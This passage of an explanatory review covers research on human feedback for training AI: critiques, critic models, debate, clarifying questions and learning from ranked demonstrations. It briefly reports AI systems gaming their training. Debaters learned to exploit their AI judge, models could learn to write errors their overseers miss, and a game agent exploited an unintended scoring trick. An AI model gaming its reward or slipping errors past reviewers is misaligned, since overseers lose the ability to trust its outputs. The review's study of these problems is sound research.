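Summaries are a better test, because the goal is vaguer. Chen and colleagues took 5,000 Reddit posts from the collection that Stiennon and colleagues had used, and asked annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of a model's summary of each. The flaw an annotator chooses also gives some information about how they weigh accuracy against completeness. Other people then compared the trained models' summaries with carefully written human ones. They preferred the ILF model's summary 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on human summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the uncorrected first drafts, so the critiques added about four percentage points.

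Using a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries beat every model in that list. When the researchers combined this method with ILF, people preferred the resulting summaries to the human ones 50.8% of the time. The researchers concluded that a model learns different things from critiques and comparisons.

Who writes the critiques also seems to matter. In an earlier project, the researchers wrote 100 critiques themselves, and ILF beat an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. With 100 critiques from hired annotators, ILF did worse than that model. Chen and colleagues think much of the difference may be because the researchers' critiques often stated what the improved summary should contain. As with the backflip, feedback worked best when it came from the people who knew what they wanted. All these models are now very old, and a current one would need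 far less help to act on a critique.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Many reward models now write a short critique of two outputs before choosing between them. Developers usually reward them only for making the same choice as a person, and with two options, a model can often match that choice for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a model and a person both prefer the first of two accounts of the French Revolution. The model rates both as accurate and chooses the first for its structure, while the person objects to historical errors in the second. The preference label is the same either way, but a system trained on the model's judgments would learn to improve its structure, whereas training on the person's would teach it to check its facts.

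When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues therefore also reward their model for giving the same reasons as the person. Another language model extracts the main points from the person's critique and the reward model's, then measures how far they overlap, counting missing and extra points as errors. The reward model gets 1 for the right choice, plus a bonus if the overlap is more than half. It gets nothing for a wrong choice, regardless of its critique. Most comparisons have no human critique, so a further model learns to predict the bonus for those.

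Across seven benchmarks, a reward model with 7 billion parameters matched the reference choices 61.6% of the time without the bonus and 63.4% with it. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The effect was larger when the researchers used each reward model to train a language model. Four AI judges, with no human judges, preferred the answers from the language model trained using the bonus in 52.3% of cases and the other model's answers in 39.4%.

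The bonus helps the model recover the reasons behind people's labels, but it also trains the model to miss errors that people miss. If the model finds an error that the person missed, it gets no credit and may lose the bonus because it included an extra point.

Another recent project, *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained models on critiques of video captions. A model drafted a detailed caption, and a trained expert wrote what was wrong or missing. The model then revised the caption, and the expert amended the critique until the caption was right. A freely available model trained on material from about 4,000 videos outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results depended heavily on whether the critiques were accurate, complete and constructive.

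But the experts could write such critiques only because they shared a vocabulary. Untrained annotators confused a zoom with a camera moving forward, and called any shot from a great height a "bird's-eye view" even when the camera wasn't pointing straight down. Cen and colleagues spent a year working with more than 100 video professionals to define about 200 terms and write rules for the difficult cases. The critiques taught the model to meet a standard that people had already written down in unusual detail, which supports the view that people should settle a goal before they give feedback on it.

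### Flaws that a rater would have missed

The second use of critiques is to help raters notice flaws. This addresses the sceptics' complaint that a label doesn't reflect flaws the rater missed. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI by asking raters to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens long. Some raters worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques written by a model. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They also gave the model's summaries lower marks, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

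Raters might have reported more faults because they accepted whatever the model suggested. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the model's critiques and 45% of the time with them, which is still less than half. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided raters' criticisms valid and 71% of the aided raters', so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

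The researchers had first tried to help people compare two answers, the usual task in RLHF, but found this harder to work with. Finding faults is only part of that task, because a rater who knows of two faults in one summary and three in the other still has to decide which is better.

### People and CriticGPT

Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and CriticGPT was trained on the rankings through RLHF. Because the contractors already knew about one serious bug, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. When the researchers left out the inserted bugs, raters agreed less often about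 which critiques were good, and the resulting critics were much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each program. McAleese and colleagues also compared reviewers on naturally occurring bugs. People working alone missed the largest number of serious problems but raised the fewest false alarms. CriticGPT alone was much more thorough, but it reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial issues. People who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working alone. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out the critic's mistakes.

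CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one rater had marked "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When people rated "flawless" answers again without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the first included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. In about three-quarters of those cases, the second person did not think the critique had found anything serious. A critique changes the feedback only if the rater agrees that the flaw is real and that it matters.

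A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false one, so critics must trade missing flaws against inventing them. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off but did not know which setting would produce the best training data. Newer critics face the same trade-off. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature journals. The points made by the best human reviewer of each paper were correct 92.3% of the time. Three AI reviewers, including GPT-5.2, were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate, but the issues they raised were more significant.

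### Whether the final judgement improves

Finding more flaws is useful for training only if raters then make better judgements. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this directly at Google DeepMind. People judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared their judgements with labels from high-quality raters. Different groups saw different combinations of an AI fact-checker's search results, quotations from its selected sources, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

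The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, because it was more accurate than people on the rest. On these, raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with search results and quotations. No other combination produced a significant improvement, including those with the reasoning and verdict, which most resemble a critique.

Seeing the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped raters only when the verdict was right. On sentences the fact-checker judged correctly, these raters reached about 85% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. On sentences it misjudged, they did significantly worse than raters without help, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Quotations and search results alone raised accuracy to 79.3% on the sentences it judged correctly and did no harm on the others. This may be because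 people can check a quotation for themselves but seem to find it hard to ignore a confident argument.

These effects also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, people from the same pool were considerably better at the task without help, and the quotations no longer improved their accuracy. The version with reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. A critic that helps new raters may therefore make the same raters less accurate a few months later.

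Raters may recognise that a critique is bad but not act on that knowledge. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct assessment (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%).

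### Debate as an aid to raters

If one critic can mislead a rater, a second critic might expose its mistakes. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Supporters of debate hope a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that is assigned an answer to argue for, and the assigned answer is correct half the time.

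Two recent studies recorded people's answers before and after this kind of help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology.

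| Study and form of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 study shows that a single adviser can do harm. Among people who started out wrong, 75% changed to the right answer when the adviser argued for it, but only 49% of those who started out right kept their answer when the adviser argued against it. Ordinary RLHF resembles the single adviser more than the debate, since the system that wrote an answer is often the only one arguing for it.

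The gain in the second study is larger but harder to interpret. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would produce, so some of its improvement could have come from people guessing again. After the debate, they were still wrong 42% of the time. Combining several people's answers, and giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

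Debate does not always help. In one version of their study, Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing arguments without letting either side reply, and this made no difference to accuracy. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate worked better when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Developers therefore cannot assume that debate will help AI raters.

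None of these experiments trained a system on feedback from raters who had help. McAleese and colleagues describe the ideal test, which would train one model on feedback from raters with a critic and another on feedback from raters without one, but they found it too expensive. Critics may stop helping once a system has learned to write errors that both the critic and the rater miss. Carro and colleagues mention early, mixed evidence from training with AI judges. In one 2026 project, debate made systems less likely to exploit flaws in their reward, but in another, the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

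### What a critic can settle about a summary

The studies that measured accuracy all used questions with a right answer, and raters can check parts of a summary in the same way. One model's summary of the post about the beach date described the young man as nervous and excited. If the post shows no sign of excitement, a critic can point this out and quote what he wrote. The rater can check the quotation in a few seconds, and if she cares about accuracy, she will probably lower her rating.

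The critic could also object that the summary leaves out the young man's three years in a relationship. The rater can confirm this, but it is a flaw only if the relationship deserves some of the 48 tokens. A critic of the young man's own summary could object just as truthfully that it mentions the relationship but not the cycling trip. Debate would not settle this, because neither side has made a false claim for the other to refute. The rater would have to rely on her own view of what matters or on whichever argument is better written, and the team has still not decided how much weight to give completeness.

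A critic can influence this trade-off even if no one intends it to. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, most of the model's critiques pointed out information missing from a summary. A rater who reads eight suggestions, mostly about omissions, may start to value completeness more. If every rater sees similar suggestions, they will all shift in the same direction, and pooling their answers will not correct the shift. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent biases like this while removing others.

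The rater's critique can do more to settle the trade-off. If she writes that background belongs in a summary only when it affects the advice, the system learns a rule that applies to many other posts. But another rater may write that a summary should always explain who the person is. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 70% of comparisons, and some of their disagreements were probably of this kind. A system that learns from both critiques has two clear but contradictory instructions, and only the team can say which one it wants.

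## Whether questions can fill in what a request leaves out

The system could ask the team which of the two rules they want. It could also have asked before there was any output to judge, since a question can be about anything the request leaves open. Asking helps only if the question is about something that matters and the person has an answer.

### How much an answer can reveal

Suppose the young man with the beach date asks an assistant to summarise his post and says nothing more. He might want the summary to be long or short, serious or light-hearted, for friends or for strangers, and meant to get advice or to tell a good story. His request therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible readings. If they are all equally likely, the assistant lacks log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. A yes-or-no answer, like a choice between two summaries, gives at most 1 bit, so the assistant needs at least four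 such answers to be sure which reading he meant.

The answer to a yes-or-no question gives a full bit only if the question splits the remaining readings into two equally likely halves, as "Should it be short?" does. "Should it be a short, light-hearted request for advice from strangers?" picks out one reading in 16, so the answer will usually be no and gives only 0.34 bits on average.

Raters in ordinary RLHF mostly compare whatever outputs the developers have. Suppose each pair of summaries differs in one of the four respects, picked at random, and the rater always chooses the version she wants. Some pairs will repeat a respect she has already settled, so it takes 8.3 comparisons on average to cover all four. A system that picks the pairs itself needs only four. With 20 respects, the figures would be 72 and 20. Researchers call it active preference learning when the system requests the comparisons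 that should be most informative.

The one-bit limit does not apply to open questions. If the assistant asks who will read the summary and why, the young man might reply that his friends will see it on their phones and he needs to know what to bring. That settles the audience and purpose, and probably the length and tone. He might also say that he doesn't want his three-year relationship mentioned, a requirement that none of the 16 readings includes. The calculation in bits leaves out this benefit because it only measures how much an answer narrows down the possibilities the assistant has already considered.

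### When a question is worth asking

An informative question may still not be worth the user's time. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, therefore value a question by how much it should improve the final result. Let h be the conversation so far, a the question, o the answer, y the result the assistant produces and U(y) its value to the user. The expected gain from asking is

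gain(a) = E_o[max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

The first term is the value of the best result the assistant could produce after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of the best result it could produce without asking. The net value of the question is the first term minus the second, minus the burden of asking, such as the user's time and irritation.

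Suppose that a summary with the wrong purpose loses 6 points of value and one with the wrong tone loses 1, and that users are evenly split on both. Guessing the purpose then loses 3 points on average, and guessing the tone loses 0.5. If asking a question loses 1 point, the assistant should ask about the purpose and guess the tone, although the answer to either question would give 1 bit of information. But if 95% of people who write such posts want advice, guessing the purpose loses only 0.3 points on average, so the assistant should guess that too. The other 5% will then get a summary that serves the wrong purpose.

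A system in an assistance game would ask for this reason, but a real assistant has to estimate these numbers. Early instruction-tuned language models did this poorly. *Active Preference Inference Using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* reports that their questions were uninformative, so they needed many exchanges with the user. One remedy, which Wang et al. (2025) describe in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, is to simulate possible answers before choosing a question.

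### Open questions, examples and written prompts

The largest test with people compares a language model's questions with people's own attempts to say what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, recruited 388 people for three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 online articles a person would like, in which of 28 scenarios they would consider it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 email addresses they would consider well formed. Email addresses have an official standard, but GPT-4 had to predict what each person believed, even if that belief was wrong.

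Each participant had five minutes to convey their views by one method, and each combination of task and method had 20 to 30 participants. Some wrote a paragraph, while others answered GPT-4's open questions, answered its yes-or-no questions, or judged examples it made up. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, which the software either drew at random or picked from 15 clusters to cover varied subjects.

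Afterwards everyone judged the test cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had said. The researchers measured how much more probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer than it had given without any information about that person. They added up this improvement over the five minutes, so a method that improved the predictions sooner scored higher.

Open questions worked better than written prompts in the article and email tasks, and about as well in the task about stealing bread. They also worked better than both ways of labelling real articles. People generally found GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and they found yes-or-no questions and examples easier.

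This is good evidence that questions can improve on a person's own written instruction. People judged the test cases by looking at them, and a description drawn out by questions predicted those judgements better than one they had written unaided. So people can state some of what they leave out of a request when somebody asks. The evidence is weaker for email addresses, where only the made-up examples did significantly better than no information. GPT-4 is also very old now. A current model would probably ask better questions, but it would also infer more from a short prompt, so the advantage of asking questions could have grown or shrunk.

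Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, argue that a system should turn the user's answers into explicit rules instead of rereading the conversation each time. Their system, CLIPR, searches sample requests for matters of taste, such as hot or cold drinks, and asks about any the user hasn't settled. It then writes numbered rules, such as always serving drinks cold. If its accuracy later drops unusually far, it can ask again and revise the rules. The table compares CLIPR with GATE, the method from the 2025 study, by the share of decisions that matched the user's preferences.

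| Test | CLIPR | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests, simulated users | 83.3% | 64.0% |
| Tidying a house, simulated users | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Fetching objects, simulated users | 67.1% | 60.3% |
| Familiar kinds of request, 30 people | 84.0% | 69.5% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of request, 30 people | 87.3% | 85.3% |

In tests with people, CLIPR had a clear advantage on familiar requests, but the small difference on unfamiliar ones could be due to chance. Hyk and Saisubramanian credit the explicit rules for the advantage. However, CLIPR also received sample requests before choosing its questions and feedback on its decisions afterwards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing rules. Another advantage of the rules is that users can read them, and 96.7% of participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately.

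### Asking about what the person forgot to teach

In GATE, a language model chooses questions using a general sense of what might matter, while in CLIPR it chooses them by examining sample requests. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use gaps in the person's earlier teaching to calculate which question to ask. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. An existing method detects such neglected features from the demonstrations, and a language model identifies irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table.

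The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and assumes that the apple hardly matters. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which she prefers. If w is the list of weights in her reward function and H measures the robot's uncertainty in bits, it picks the pair with the largest value of

H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

This is the expected drop in uncertainty once she has answered. Her answer can give up to 1 bit if the robot has no idea which movement she will choose, but at most 0.29 bits if it is already 95% sure.

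In simulations, the robot's learned behaviour scored 13.0% higher after five queries than with standard active learning, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in a scene where the demonstrations had neglected two features. Standard active learning did worse because it started from what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features, so its first queries went to correcting the resulting errors.

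Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell the person which feature it was unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In Xing's terms, this should increase the attention paid to a hidden difference. Twelve people tried the method with and without this explanation, and with and without the corrected starting beliefs, answering ten queries per task on two tasks each time. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate gains.

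The study shows that people can convey a goal more efficiently when the robot asks about the right thing. But the researchers told participants the four objectives and gave the robot a correct list of the neglected features. The method has not been tested with people when the robot has to find those features itself.

Directing attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few explained queries and then declined, because the answers did not indicate how to balance that feature against the others. Some participants raised the same concern. One was unsure how much priority to give the feature, and another liked balancing the features without help. OpenAI's instruction sheet for summaries left this kind of trade-off open, so questions about one quality at a time would not have completed it.

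### Training a model to ask

M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask better questions about images. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details and hid up to 15 of them. The model saw only a natural-sounding request that contained the remaining details. It could ask one question for each hidden detail, and a second model with the full description answered only those questions. The first model then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained.

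With 78 new images and a simulated user who answered every question, training raised the share of details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant could not ask anything, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the model had learned to ask rather than just to guess. When the trained models decided for themselves when to stop, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details.

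The reward counted all details equally, so it taught the assistant to uncover as many details as possible, not necessarily the most important ones. M R and colleagues found that weighting the details by importance did not change how the conditions ranked. But a language model supplied those weights, and users might have ranked the details differently.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people in a preregistered study. Each person described six photographs, three to the trained version and three to the original. They could answer up to 15 questions about each photograph and stop whenever they liked.

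| Average per photograph | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity between the final text and the full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

People got better results from fewer questions and in less time, although the questions and answers were longer. The images generated from the descriptions also improved. The gains were much smaller than in simulation, where training had added between 0.040 and 0.195 to the similarity scores, compared with 0.014 to 0.034 with people. One possible reason is that people left out less to begin with, since their first descriptions had a median length of 74 words. The similarity scores came from a computer model of meaning, so the study does not show whether people noticed the difference or cared about it.

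### Asking or assuming

An assistant can annoy people by asking too many questions or by guessing wrong. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured both problems using ambiguous requests for facts, database searches and charts. A request about "senior" employees, for example, could refer to age, rank or years of service. For each reading, the researchers listed the choices that distinguish it from the others. A simulated user revealed one of these choices if the model asked about it or got it wrong. If the model asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgement.

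The table shows how GPT-5.4 handled the requests for facts. A "clean" conversation has no wrong assumptions, repeated questions or irrelevant questions. The score for irrelevant questions penalises early ones less.

| Instruction to the model | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
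| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| A prompt refined using past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Unless told to ask questions, the model usually answered straight away. When told to ask, it avoided about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it also asked for confirmation of things it had already inferred correctly and kept asking about finer details of points already settled. The average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. For charts, though, the same instruction raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%.

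To write the refined prompt, Dutta and colleagues had an AI tool review 600 earlier conversations from the three benchmarks for recurring mistakes. The refined prompt produced the largest share of clean conversations on all three, but never more than 45%. It had little effect on accuracy, so its main benefit was smoother conversations. The results suggest that current models can ask useful questions but are poor at judging which ones are worth the user's time.

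These runs show what a model does by default in a test, and deployed assistants may ask more or less often. There is some evidence from ordinary use about what users do after a wrong guess. Li and colleagues cite work by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of chatbot conversations. The most common kind, at about 35% of cases, was a user rephrasing her request, presumably because the model had misunderstood it. These users supplied the missing information, but only after reading an answer they didn't want.

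### Coding agents with incomplete requests

Wrong guesses waste more work when an agent runs for hours before anyone sees the result. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, gave coding agents underspecified reports of software problems. Letting the agents question a simulated user improved their performance by up to 74%. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) notes that most such studies concern single functions or repairs to existing code, where a missing detail has a limited effect. When an agent builds a program from nothing, the same omission can affect its whole structure.

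Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, studied this harder case with 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance website Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. It questions a simulated client until it is ready, then builds the software without further help. It passes only if the software passes every acceptance test. The researchers ran two of their nine models under three conditions:

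| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped both models a great deal because the tests check for particular inputs, outputs and rules that nobody could guess from the request. It closed 62% of the gap for the first model and just over half for the second. The rest of the gap remained at least partly because the agents failed to ask about some requirements and misunderstood others. When the researchers later asked the agents about initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, each of the nine models got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong.

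GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions. The researchers did not test it with the full requirements, so its failures could be due to missing information or difficulty with the programming. They also told agents to clarify important details before starting, so the benchmark does not measure how often agents would ask on their own.

### Users who do not have an answer yet

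The experiments with coding agents and those of Dutta and colleagues used only simulated users, so it is unknown whether their gains would hold with people. The methods for robots, images and household requests also helped real people, though sometimes less than they helped simulated users. But in almost all of these experiments, the answer existed before the system asked. The simulated users had a list of preferences, M R's participants could look at the photograph throughout, and Merker's participants had been told the objectives. Hyk and Saisubramanian kept a fixed preference profile throughout their user study.

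The coding benchmark's developers reconstructed each client's requirements from the whole of a real conversation with a freelancer, using the final version of any requirement the client had changed. The simulated client therefore starts with requirements that the real client may have taken weeks to work out. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the real conversation, and the rest came up later. The timing does not show whether clients already knew the later requirements or discovered them as the work progressed.

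Some of the scoring rules are misleading if a user is still working out what she wants. Dutta and colleagues count a question as irrelevant if it concerns anything outside the user's list. For a real user, such a question might be the most useful of all, because it could make her notice something she had not considered. Similarly, some EvalGen participants discovered new criteria when they looked at outputs.

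CLIPR has a similar problem when a user changes her mind. It rejects any new rule that would make it less accurate on decisions the user has already judged. This check protected it well against a simulated user who gave deliberately misleading answers, blocking 12 of 14 proposed changes in the kitchen tests. But a user who has changed her mind will also contradict her earlier judgements, so the check may block her new rule. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable while the system is in use.

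The 2025 study with GPT-4 comes closest to testing people with unsettled views, because participants brought their own opinions. They had probably thought least about when it is acceptable to steal bread, and that was also the task where open questions had no clear advantage over a written paragraph. This fits the idea that questions are better at drawing out an existing preference than at helping someone form one. But one task is weak evidence, and with so few people per method, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

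If people partly construct their preferences when asked, a question can also lead them. If an assistant asks the young man whether strangers should know how terrified he is, he may decide not to mention it. Li and his co-authors had no real users in the coding study to check this with, but the researchers in the GPT-4 study checked by comparing people who had answered the model's questions with people who had only written a prompt. Similar shares of both groups said yes to each test case, which makes a large shift in one direction unlikely. But if the questions moved ten people from yes to no and ten others from no to yes, the shares would stay the same. A better test would be to vary the wording of a question at random and see whether the answers change.

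People also get tired of answering. M R's participants answered a median of three questions about each photograph, out of a possible 15. The researchers had tried to prepare for this by training another version of the assistant with simulated users who lost patience at random. With impatient simulated users, that version recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient ones. Real people answered fewer questions from the better assistant, which suggests that their patience depended on more than the number of questions. M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, a good assistant has to ask its most important questions first, because users may stop answering while details are still missing.

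### Rules compiled from comparisons

A person who cannot answer a general question may still be able to choose between two examples. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) turn such choices into a written specification. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers, each marked with the preferred one, and proposes principles that would explain the choices. The software merges similar principles and checks them against other pairs. Another model then writes up the best ones as instructions of 150 to 300 words, which go in front of every request.

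They compared this with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 1,000 pairs, using the same base model and seven datasets that ranged from mathematics to therapy. Another language model judged the answers to about 100 new requests per dataset. On average, it preferred the answers written under the compiled specification to the DPO model's answers 75% of the time.

The result is less impressive given that the specification and DPO did about equally well against the unmodified model, beating it 70% and 71% of the time. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the figures were 66% and 71%. If a single quality score explained the judge's verdicts, the specification should have beaten DPO on those questions only about 44% of the time, but it won 83%. The judge's preferences were inconsistent, forming a cycle for 13% to 25% of requests. No people judged the answers, so it is safer to conclude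 that 20 comparisons can produce a useful specification than that they can replace 1,000.

The method did worst on a dataset of general requests for help, where the specification beat the unmodified model only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for DPO. Krishnan and colleagues think a few principles cannot cover such varied preferences. They recommend the method for narrow tasks with a clear standard, which would include summarising forum posts but not acting as a general assistant.

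Twenty comparisons contain at most 20 bits of information about the person's preferences, which is less than three characters of plain text. That is too little to determine a specification of 150 words or more, so most of its content has to come from the answers in the pairs and from what the language models had already learned about good code or good therapy. The model that proposes the principles receives the person's choices but not her reasons, which it must infer. The inferred reasons may include something she could not have put into words, or they may be wrong. Because the specification is in ordinary language, she can read and correct it, though Krishnan and colleagues have not yet tested this with people.

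## Whether a model can learn more than its feedback contains

Ordinary training may produce a system with better judgement than its teachers, just as Krishnan and colleagues' specification contained more than the 20 comparisons behind it. The system can average out its teachers' errors, continue a trend beyond the best example they gave it, or draw on what it learned before the feedback began.

### Averaging out errors

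Suppose that five raters each pick the better of two summaries 70% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A reward model can be right more often than the labels it learned from, even with only one label per pair, because it pools what it learns from similar pairs. Suppose one summary in each of many pairs has a wrong date, and raters mislabel a random 30% of these pairs. Raters still prefer the summary with the right date most of the time, so with enough labels, the reward model learns to prefer the right date every time.

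Suppose instead that 20% of the pairs contain a trap that fools every rater, and that each rater is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is now right only 79% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise this above 80%. Two raters also agree more often, giving the same answer on about 83% of pairs, compared with 58% if their errors were independent. High agreement, usually a good sign in a set of labels, here means that pooling helps less.

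Some newer methods use no human raters and instead reward a model when its answer matches most of its other answers to the same question. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. A model with a misconception will probably repeat it in most of its answers, and these methods will then reward the error.

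### Doing better than the best demonstration

Averaging helps little when every example is poor. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with T-REX, a method that learns from ranked examples. T-REX starts with a set of recordings of an agent at work, often about a dozen, ordered from worst to best. It cuts short clips from them and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model that gives clips from better recordings a higher total score. A new agent then trains on that reward model without further feedback.

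Older forms of inverse reinforcement learning look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, which leaves little room to improve on them. T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If a robot travels one, two and three metres in demonstrations ranked from worst to best, a reward for distance explains the ranking. That reward also ranks ten metres above three, although nobody has shown the robot how to travel ten.

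Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using recordings of partly trained agents and hiding the score from the reward model. The table compares T-REX with the best recording and with a standard imitation method trained on the same recordings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
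| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, although each figure comes from the best of three training runs. To see whether the reward models had learned the goal, Brown and colleagues tested them on play much better than any of the demonstrations. The models' predictions tracked the true score well in five games, but not in Q*bert, where the improvement was largest. There the agent had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations, so its success owes more to luck than to a reward model that had learned the goal. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long, close games.

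These rankings came from the true scores. When crowd workers ranked the recordings instead, six people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the most common answer and dropped ties. The resulting rankings were 63% to 88% accurate. Six independent raters who were each right 70% of the time would have reached about 91%, so where accuracy was lowest, the workers must have been close to guessing or making the same mistakes. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

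The method depends on the trend continuing. In an arcade game a higher score is always better, but many qualities, such as the length of a summary, are good only up to a point. Past that point, extrapolation becomes over-optimisation. The rankings do not show where the trend stops, so somebody has to judge the new behaviour.

T-REX is therefore good evidence that a system can outperform the person who demonstrates a task. It does not show that a system can exceed the judgment of the person who ranks the demonstrations, because that ranking already had to be mostly right.

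### Feedback that selects a concept

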